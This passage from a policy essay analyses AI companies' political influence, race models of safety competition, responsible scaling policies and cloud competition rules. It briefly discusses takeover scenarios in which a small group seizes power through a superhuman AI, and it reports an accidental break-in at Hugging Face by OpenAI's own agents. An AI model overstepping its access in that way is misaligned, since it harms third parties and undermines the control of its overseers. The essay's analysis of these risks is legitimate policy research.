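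The pro-safety groups' record was more mixed than Hashim's summary suggests, because Bores was the candidate they backed most heavily. Stan also cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. A candidate's party seems to have mattered far more than which AI group paid for the adverts.

Leading the Future had looked very successful before November, with 25 of the 28 candidates it backed winning their primaries, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. But a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose methods the AI groups have copied. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive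 races.

*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports an early count in which the side the two industries spent money to support had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by 4 November. Crypto groups spent about two-thirds of the $250 million, so the result is better evidence about crypto than about AI.

The adverts make the results even harder to interpret as a verdict on AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advert praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A voter who rejected either candidate was not necessarily rejecting the AI industry's policies.

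Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes more influence to voters' anxiety about AI. The clearest evidence of that anxiety comes from local votes on data centres. Stan reports that the industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The industry's spending may also have strengthened its opponents. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races with adverts about holding technology companies to account, compared with two adverts that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against those companies and wanted the Democrats to win, so it has reason to play up the trend. Brad Carson, who founded Public First, had predicted such a backlash. He told NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public opinion than $100 million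 and 15%.

In the midterms, tens of millions of dollars were not enough to secure a friendly Congress when public opinion and the national swing went the other way. The results don't measure how many votes the money won, because a losing candidate might have done even worse without it. Estimating this would require comparing similar races with and without the spending, and one competitive race is far too few.

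Super PACs can also influence lawmakers without spending against them, as long as those lawmakers fear an attack. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less after November. This may be the most important effect of the results, and it would show in how members vote on AI bills in 2027.

The elections are very weak evidence about lobbying or expertise, because lobbyists and advisers deal with whoever holds office. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the outgoing Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. A lobbyist who gets one definition changed in one of those bills could achieve more than a super PAC whose candidate wins a Senate seat. New members may also know less about AI than their predecessors, and so rely more on company experts.

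### Delay in the European Union

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that would delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. According to the National Law Review, the amendments took effect in July 2026 and moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

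The companies got much of what they had asked for. But the technical standards on how to comply were late, so there was a good case for some delay even without lobbying. The American government was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules. To establish influence, an investigator would need drafts or minutes showing that officials changed their plans because of what companies told them. To establish capture, the investigator would also have to show that the delay left the public worse off, for example because an unsafe hiring system went without checks that were ready to use.

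Earlier lobbying on the same law was more specific. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the rules on high-risk systems narrowly. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold for stricter duties. Researchers can compare requests this precise with the final wording of the law.

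### From policy to money

Government decisions can make an AI company richer, but many of those decisions also help its rivals. In June and July 2025, the US Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts gave these four companies an advantage over smaller developers, but not over one another.

In 2025 Congress restored a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of domestic research from their taxable income at once, instead of over five years. The Tech Oversight Project says the tech industry had lobbied for this for years. If a profitable company spends $10 billion on research and pays tax at 21%, the immediate deduction cuts its first-year tax bill by $2.1 billion. The five-year rule would have cut it by $210 million, because companies could deduct only a tenth of the cost in the first year. The company would have got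 the rest later, so its gain is the use of the money in the meantime. A developer whose losses already cancel out its taxable income gains little at first. The rule therefore favours profitable companies such as Google, though it also covers research at carmakers and drug companies.

A government can use export licences to control whether a company sells in a foreign market. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 chip sales in China in return for the licences it needed. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. These arrangements gave Nvidia another chance to compete in a huge market and gave the government income from sales it had blocked as a danger to national security.

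Permits affect how quickly companies can turn money into compute. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up approvals for large data centres and make federal land available for them. Only projects above a certain size or cost qualified automatically, which favoured companies building on the largest scale. But state and local governments control many other approvals, and the ballot measures show how strongly local voters can resist.

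The government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants that the previous administration had awarded but not yet paid. The stake gives the government a financial reason to help Intel, which it could do by buying Intel's chips or pressing other firms to buy them.

Federal limits on state AI laws would save developers the cost of complying with many sets of rules. Since that cost is largely fixed, a uniform national rule could help a small company more than a big one. But if the states' strictest rules apply only to the largest developers, as New York's do, those developers gain most from federal limits.

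The Tech Oversight Project says that technology companies became the main funders of Trump's $300 million White House ballroom, and that his administration then dropped investigations into their practices. The administration may have done this in return for the money, or it may have wanted to drop the cases anyway. Coincidence would be a less plausible explanation if it dropped cases against donors more often than similar cases against companies that gave nothing.

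### When governments have the upper hand

Several of these cases also show how much power governments have over companies. Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Nvidia had to negotiate for its Chinese sales because the US government had stopped them in April 2025. The halt left the company with a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and other commitments.

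Anthropic had a more open conflict with the government. In February 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term usually meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, while a related case continued in Washington.

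If commercial power translated easily into political power, Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, should have been able to avoid this. Its lobbying and its $20 million donation evidently did not protect it, and the donation may even have hurt it with an administration that opposed its views on regulation. But Anthropic still grew, making a profit in the second quarter and completing a record share sale. A company with enough private customers can withstand losing some government business, and an independent court gave Anthropic a way to resist.

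Chinese companies have less protection. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. That order also limited what Nvidia could earn from its licences.

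The largest states also have far more resources than any company. No company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, although no country earns more than a quarter of it. States can also pass laws, freeze bank accounts and arrest people. These advantages make a company less likely to dominate a determined government, but they don't make concentrated power less of a concern. A president who can reward friendly developers and punish others could gain control over the technology without owning any of it.

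### Forethought's estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, tries to compare the danger from governments with the danger from companies. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Most of this comes from scenarios that involve a head of government. The two most likely are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Scenarios that depend on company leaders alone add up to about 8%. The figure is lower mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could see the threat coming and stop it.

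The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the probability from these scenarios falls to about 11.5%, plus whatever risk remains if the conditions fail. Perfect alignment does not prevent this kind of danger. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) describes a small group seizing power because it controls a superhuman AI system that acts on its behalf.

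These numbers are judgements, as nonplus makes clear. They combine intuitive estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitive estimates. The model can therefore show whether the guesses are consistent with each other, but not whether any of them is right. The ranges around the figures are also wide. The estimates do not confirm the expert panel's 11% for power centralization, because that figure covered many less extreme outcomes and only the years to 2030.

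The comparison between governments and companies is more useful than the total because it suggests that the most dangerous form of the loop is a partnership in which a leader provides legal authority and force and a company provides AI. The 8% would then understate the role of companies, because it excludes the scenario in which a democratic leader needs a company's help. Anthropic's refusal to lift its restrictions shows that a company can decline such a partnership, but one refusal may not be enough. OpenAI's quick agreement shows that a government can turn to another supplier, although that agreement was for military work and not for a seizure of power.

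### How to recognise a closed loop

A simple calculation shows how strong each half of the loop would have to be. Suppose a company spends a share *s* of every extra dollar of profit on politics, and each dollar of political spending later brings in *r* dollars of profit. An initial gain of $1 then produces a further gain of *s* × *r* dollars, which produces another of (*s* × *r*)², and so on. As long as *s* × *r* is below 1, the total is

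1/(1 − *s* × *r*)

With *s* = 1% and *r* = 20, the total is $1.25, so politics adds a quarter to the original gain before the loop fades. The gains would keep growing only if *r* were above 100. Lobbying is cheap enough that a single decision, such as an export licence, could bring returns of that size. Such returns are less likely to hold for every extra dollar, because companies seek the most valuable favours first and other groups respond. Even a fading loop could keep a leading company ahead if its rivals had no similar help.

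The calculation leaves out political power that a company gains without spending, as it may when a government depends on its models for government work or a town depends on the taxes it pays. The calculation also treats politics as a steady source of profit, but Nvidia's experience shows that a government can take back what it gave and charge for returning it.

To show a closed loop between commercial and political power, evidence would have to trace every step for one company. The company would have to ask for a particular decision, and officials would have to change their plans because of its money, advice or threats. The decision would then have to benefit the company more than its rivals, and the company would have to use part of the gain to win the next decision. The cases from 2025 and 2026 each document only part of this process. The research tax break followed years of lobbying, but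 it helped thousands of companies. Nvidia's licences were specific and valuable, but the government charged the company for them.

Researchers could compare many companies' lobbying and donations with the contracts, licences and dropped investigations they receive. They would need to compare companies of similar size and quality, because a large developer with a good model may win contracts on merit and also spend more on lobbying. Decisions made just before and after a change of power would be especially informative. If companies that had supported the losing party lost contracts to equally good rivals that had supported the winners, that would suggest their political ties had helped them win those contracts. If contracts kept going to the best or cheapest supplier whichever party was in power, the case that political power becomes commercial power would look weak.

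## Does competition between developers weaken safeguards?

Whether breaking up a dominant AI company would make AI safer depends partly on whether rivalry makes developers careless. The earlier calculation of the risk from three or twenty developers assumed that each was equally careful however many rivals it had. In models of technology races, a developer's level of care can depend on how many rivals it has.

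### How a race can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

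A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, but it can stand for any reason to prefer winning, including money. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI riskier by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

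*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals reduce safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI riskier. The gain from cutting corners stays the same.

With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. The paper's formulas give these risks for *µ* = 1 when teams know more, or care less about winning:

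| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous in every column when teams know about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can maintain. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives 90%.

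Adding teams can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether teams know each other's capability. With *µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability.

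### Where the model may mislead

The teams in this model have more reason to be careful than real developers in one way, because a disaster wipes out everything the winner could have gained. A real company might profit from a risky release and leave most of the harm to other people. But real developers also face customers, courts and regulators, and have to sell another AI model next year, which gives them reasons to be careful that the teams don't have.

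Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies may race indefinitely to stay ahead, and that coming second can have benefits because a late entrant can learn from the leader's research. If being first brings little advantage, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

Later models change such assumptions and reach different results. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) assume that companies copy whichever strategy has worked best. In a short race, companies that ignore safety always win. But ignoring safety conflicts with the public interest only for some combinations of risk and speed, so blanket rules may not have the intended effect. In a long race, society would even benefit under some conditions if companies took more risks.

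*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) models a contest in which losers do not recover what they spent. Only the strongest teams find it worth entering, so Naudé and Dimitri expect the number of competitors to stay small. In their model the number is small because the race is expensive, which does not assure that the competitors are cautious.

### When rivals can cooperate on safety

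Askell and colleagues, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, looked for conditions under which companies would be careful despite competing. Suppose a company expects to gain *a* if it and its rival are both careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if neither is careful. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, being careful pays when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

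Cooperation is therefore more likely if companies trust one another (high *p*), gain a lot when everyone is careful (high *a*) and lose little by being careful alone (high *b*). It also helps if they gain little by cheating (low *c*) and do badly when nobody is careful (low *d*).

Trusting a rival to be careful may not be enough to make a company careful. Suppose a company gains $10 billion if both are careful (*a*), $2 billion if only it is careful (*b*), $12 billion if only its rival is careful (*c*) and $4 billion if neither is (*d*). Carelessness then earns it $2 billion more whatever the rival does. If lawsuits and lost customers cut *c* to $7 billion, being careful has the higher expected gain when the company thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to be careful too, so evidence about the rival's behaviour can change its decision.

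Information about rivals can make a race more dangerous or safer, depending on what developers learn. Armstrong and colleagues found that races become more dangerous when teams know how capable their rivals are, because they can then judge how much safety to give up. Askell and colleagues want companies to learn how careful their rivals are, which gives them a reason to be careful too. Developers share this second kind of information when they publish their safety tests, and the first kind when they publish their training progress.

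Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would weaken this effect, since rivals might not get another chance to retaliate. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading developers are close together. In 2018, OpenAI tried to address this by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful and well-intentioned project that came close to AGI before it did.

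Industries have sometimes policed themselves. Askell and colleagues cite the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which experts generally consider more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry. One likely reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear body and can impose penalties.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out which safeguards a model would need at each level of capability, and implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if it could not provide them. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

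In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a later revision, explains this as a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

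This is strong evidence that Anthropic's managers think competition limits how careful they can be, but weaker evidence that competition has already made Anthropic's models less safe. The policy states that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. A company also has reason to blame its rivals for a decision it might have made anyway.

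Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too in its announcement: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become more interested in growth than in safety, and no company acting alone could achieve the highest level of security against theft. These difficulties would exist without competitors. But competition makes them more dangerous, because a developer with no competitors could wait until the tests and the security improved.

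Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which the race model predicts the least safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to it.

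The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Starting with the policy's second version in October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and think it more honest to drop a promise than to keep one it wouldn't follow. They add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, describes harsher critics outside the company who concluded that such promises are now worthless. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the change lowered *p* for every company that had taken the promise seriously.

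OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks, has had a similar clause since April 2025. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI would still have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

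Two companies that both followed this clause could not keep weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. The danger comes from a third company without such a rule. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 90% of dangerous requests and a careless newcomer's stop 40%. The clause could let OpenAI weaken its filters until they stopped just over 40%, on the argument that criminals would use the newcomer's model anyway. Every company with a similar clause would then only have to stay slightly safer than the least careful serious competitor.

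Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted all the framework's provisions by strength, from actions it allows to actions it demands. They also compared its priorities with the same list of 24 risks that the expert panel rated. The framework prioritizes testing in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues concluded that it requests these tests but demands nothing. The chief executive can reject a safety group's recommendations, and only the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

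Coggins and colleagues find that the framework requires nothing, but this follows largely from their method. They reach that finding partly because the framework is only a document, and any voluntary policy would fail that test. They studied one company's text and not its conduct, so they cannot show that competition weakened the framework. Saeri also led the panel study, so the two studies do not support the structural explanation wholly independently. The more useful finding is how much the framework leaves to one executive, who would face the pressure of a race directly.

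There is some sign of haste in practice. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI's safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4, and the framework favours automated tests that suit more frequent releases. Shorter reviews could mean that OpenAI was cutting corners to keep up, or that it had learned to test more efficiently. Telling which is true would require comparing how many problems the long and short reviews missed.

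### Companies that slowed down

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that a company in a close race can still slow down. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cyberattacks, the level at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. A voluntary framework can therefore affect a release even though nobody outside the company can enforce it.

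OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence against the race model because the company was responding to an accidental break-in at Hugging Face by its own agents. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position and asked for rules that would bind its rivals too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also begun rewriting the framework itself in August.

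Some safeguards burden developers less than race models suggest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% extra compute. If the same overhead applied to a training run with a fixed budget, the model's reducible loss would be only about 0.9% higher, using the illustrative scaling-law exponent of 0.05 from earlier. Anthropic reported that it had introduced its current protections against chemical and biological weapons unilaterally and at reasonable cost. Protection against the best-equipped governments would cost far more, so competition may do a great deal of harm to expensive safeguards like these but little to the others.

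Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners is another case of restraint, although withholding a model can also give its developer an advantage.

Customers can reward caution if they can tell which products are safe. For example, Waymo's self-driving cars succeeded while Cruise lost its licence, though a regulator made that decision, not customers. Customers can also punish the wrong companies. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) found that carmakers with better reputations lost more business after recalls in the United States. An AI company known for safety might also lose business if it admitted to a problem that its rivals kept quiet.

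Businesses often pay more for an AI supplier they can hold to account, which gives developers a reason to be reliable. That incentive is much stronger for preventing leaked customer data and wrong answers than for preventing help with a bioweapon, where the victims would be strangers to both the developer and the customer. Askell and colleagues note that drug companies generally do not race to the bottom on safety, even though being first to market is valuable. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together make selling unsafe drugs expensive.

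### Emissions tests and banks

Many American drivers must have their cars' emissions tested at a private garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed a considerably higher share of cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The results suggest that some garages illegally passed dirty cars to keep customers.

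The study is relevant to AI because it shows that competition can weaken a safeguard when customers benefit from the weakness and other people bear the harm. Drivers want their cars to pass the emissions test, even if the exhaust harms other people. Some AI customers similarly want a model that refuses fewer requests, even though it might also help criminals.

But New York limited what garages could charge for a test, so they could hardly compete on price, and leniency was one of the few ways to attract customers. AI developers, by contrast, can compete on price and quality. The closest counterpart to a garage may be an outside evaluator that a developer chooses. If developers can shop around, more competition among evaluators could make the tests easier to pass.

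Research on banks is more divided. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition leads banks to take more risks because it reduces the future profits they would lose if they failed. He found that American banks with more market power held more capital and paid less to borrow from uninsured lenders, which suggests that lenders thought them safer.

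Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, found the opposite pattern, with banks in more concentrated markets more likely to fail. This held both among about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and among about 2,600 banks in 134 less industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. One explanation is that banks with little competition charge higher interest, which pushes borrowers into riskier projects to earn enough to repay.

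*Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) helps to explain how both results could hold. Across 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, banking crises were less likely where a few banks held most of the assets, but more likely where rules and institutions restricted competition. Concentration therefore cannot simply be used as a measure of weak competition. These are correlations between countries, and countries with a few large banks may differ in other ways that the study did not measure.

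Keeley's argument carries over to AI fairly well. A developer that expects decades of profit has more to lose from a disaster than one that will go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds. The argument about interest rates has no obvious equivalent in AI, but another danger of concentration does. A very large bank may take risks because it expects a government rescue, and an AI company on which a government depends might expect similar protection. Supervisors require banks to hold capital, so the studies mostly measure the effects of competition in an industry with binding rules, and AI has had far fewer such rules.

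### The number of rivals, the leader's margin and the prize

The number of competitors, the leader's margin and the prize for winning can each change independently, but people who ask whether competition is dangerous often confuse them. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and everyone knows this. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information formula, the leader's margin is 0.3, and *e* serves as the prize.

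| What happens | Developers | Leader's margin | Prize (*e*) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 70% |
| The leader buys the second company and gains no capability | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 60% |
| The second and third merge and reach 0.8 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 90% |
| The third splits into two companies at 0.4 each | 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 70% |
| The leader splits into two companies at 0.7 each | 4 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
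| The prize halves | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show that the risk depends on more than the number of developers. Two of the changes leave two developers, and the risk is 60% after one and 90% after the other. Two other changes leave four developers, but only the split that removes the leader's margin raises the risk. A smaller prize lowers the risk without changing the number of developers.

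Developers can race each other to release models even in a concentrated market. When Korinek and Vipra surveyed the four top-rated developers in November 2024, all four had released or updated their leading model within about three months. OpenAI repeatedly issued an update shortly after a rival took first place. Yet a market split equally among four companies would score 2,500 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which counts as highly concentrated.

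Korinek and Vipra attribute the rush to the expectation of enormous future rewards. If executives think the first company to automate its own research will gain a permanent lead, *e* is high even if the lead would fade within a year. Evidence that rivals catch up quickly could then make the race less intense, provided the executives believe it. But the leader would also learn from it that its margin is small, which would give it a reason to race harder.

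A large lead doesn't guarantee caution either. The leader must know it is ahead, and Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if there is clear evidence that Anthropic is. The leader must also bear enough of the possible harm to want to use its lead on safety. The race model assumes that it does, because the winner loses everything in a disaster. A dominant company that could leave the damage to the public might use its lead to pursue profit instead.

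The effect of breaking up AI companies on safety depends on which company a government splits and how. Dividing a leading developer into two equal competitors would probably increase the pressure to cut corners, unless binding rules applied to both. Separating a developer from a cloud business would not change the number of developers, but it could narrow the leader's margin if rivals got better access to chips. Leaving today's companies intact would not end the race, because the leaders are already close together and expect a very large prize.

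## Governing compute, markets and access to models

Governments have several tools to address economies of scale in compute and advantages from model access. These tools weaken different links, and each would draw objections from people who hold at least one of the views described earlier.

| Instrument | Link it could weaken | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Merger and partnership review | Cloud companies' control of developers that might become rivals | Competition view: startups need the cloud companies' money |
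| Cloud switching rules | Customers' dependence on one cloud and the models it favours | Competition view: cheaper models already give customers a choice |
| Fair-access rules for models | A developer's use of its best model to favour its own products and research | Technical-safety view: they spread systems that nobody can reliably control |
| Separating clouds from model businesses | A cloud owner's reason to favour its own developer | Competition view: a combined company can charge less |
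| Public compute | Dependence on commercial clouds for chips | Fewer-developers view: more organisations could train powerful models |
| Open weights | Dependence on a developer's permission | Fewer-developers view: nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Reporting, licensing and export controls on compute | Unsupervised growth at the largest scale | Narayanan and Kapoor: such limits concentrate power and soon fail |

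### Reviewing mergers and partnerships

Merger review lets authorities stop a purchase that would reduce competition. Korinek and Vipra propose giving them stronger powers to act before a deal closes, because the buyer may already have absorbed the target's trade secrets by the time a court undoes the merger.

Many AI deals escape merger review because nobody buys a whole company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined several in 2024 and 2025. It treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's staff as a merger but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. It decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not qualify for review. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify either, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control.

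Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had obtained shares of revenue, some rights of control and access to sensitive technical information through their partnerships with AI developers. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for these developers to switch cloud providers and could affect other developers' access to compute, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

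American courts have gone a little further. To remedy Google's illegal monopoly in search, a federal judge barred the company in September 2025 from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app. The Justice Department had asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025.

Blocking the cloud companies' investments might have reduced competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic relied partly on that money to overtake Google. An authority could instead allow an investment but forbid the most harmful terms, such as exclusivity or the investor's access to a developer's technical secrets. Exclusivity can also end without an order, as it did in 2025 when Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud supplier.

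A crash would make merger decisions harder. If a company is about to fail and its staff and equipment would otherwise leave the market, American and European law can allow a merger that authorities would normally block. If Wheeler is right that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a crash, merging firms will often claim this exception, and authorities will have little time to check whether it applies.

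### Cloud rules in the EU, the UK and the US

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission made Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure the first cloud services subject to the EU's Digital Markets Act. The Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses need in order to reach customers, without requiring the Commission to prove an abuse first. According to *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the companies have six months to comply. The Commission says that proprietary features make it hard for businesses to leave either cloud, and that large investments in AI reinforce the two companies' positions.

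The Act had not covered cloud companies because its usual test counts users. A platform normally qualifies if it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Clouds sell mainly through contracts with companies, and the users behind each contract are hard to count. The Commission therefore had to investigate the two companies individually, which took just over a year.

Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets*, identifies two duties in the Digital Markets Act that clearly fit cloud services. Amazon and Microsoft must let customers switch between the software services they use through the cloud and move their data continuously and in real time. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Few of the Act's other duties suit cloud services, and the European Commission is still investigating whether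 the Act can deal with the sector properly.

Interoperability would help customers combine services from different companies, but the EU's rules on it do not currently apply to the cloud. The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026) quotes the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, as saying that the Commission is checking whether to extend the rules to the cloud. She also promised more investigations of AI and cloud companies.

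The UK has relied more on persuasion. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* ended in July 2025 with a recommendation to consider AWS and Microsoft for "strategic market status", the British counterpart of gatekeeper status. The CMA attributed lock-in partly to egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud. At an illustrative five cents a gigabyte, moving 10 million gigabytes would cost a company $500,000, plus the cost of rewriting any software for its new supplier.

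In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) chose not to open a strategic market status investigation into Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud business. Both companies had offered to improve interoperability and lower the fees British customers pay to move data out of their clouds, and the CMA said it would review their progress after six months. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation* points out that these promises are not binding. Kip Meek, who had chaired the earlier cloud investigation, told The Stack, in *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, that the decision was sensible and pragmatic, and that voluntary changes help avoid the unintended consequences of a remedy. In October the CMA concluded that the two companies could do more. According to the CMA's *Business software and cloud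 services* (2026), it began collecting evidence in November on the tools that cloud developers use to control logins and run applications across many machines.

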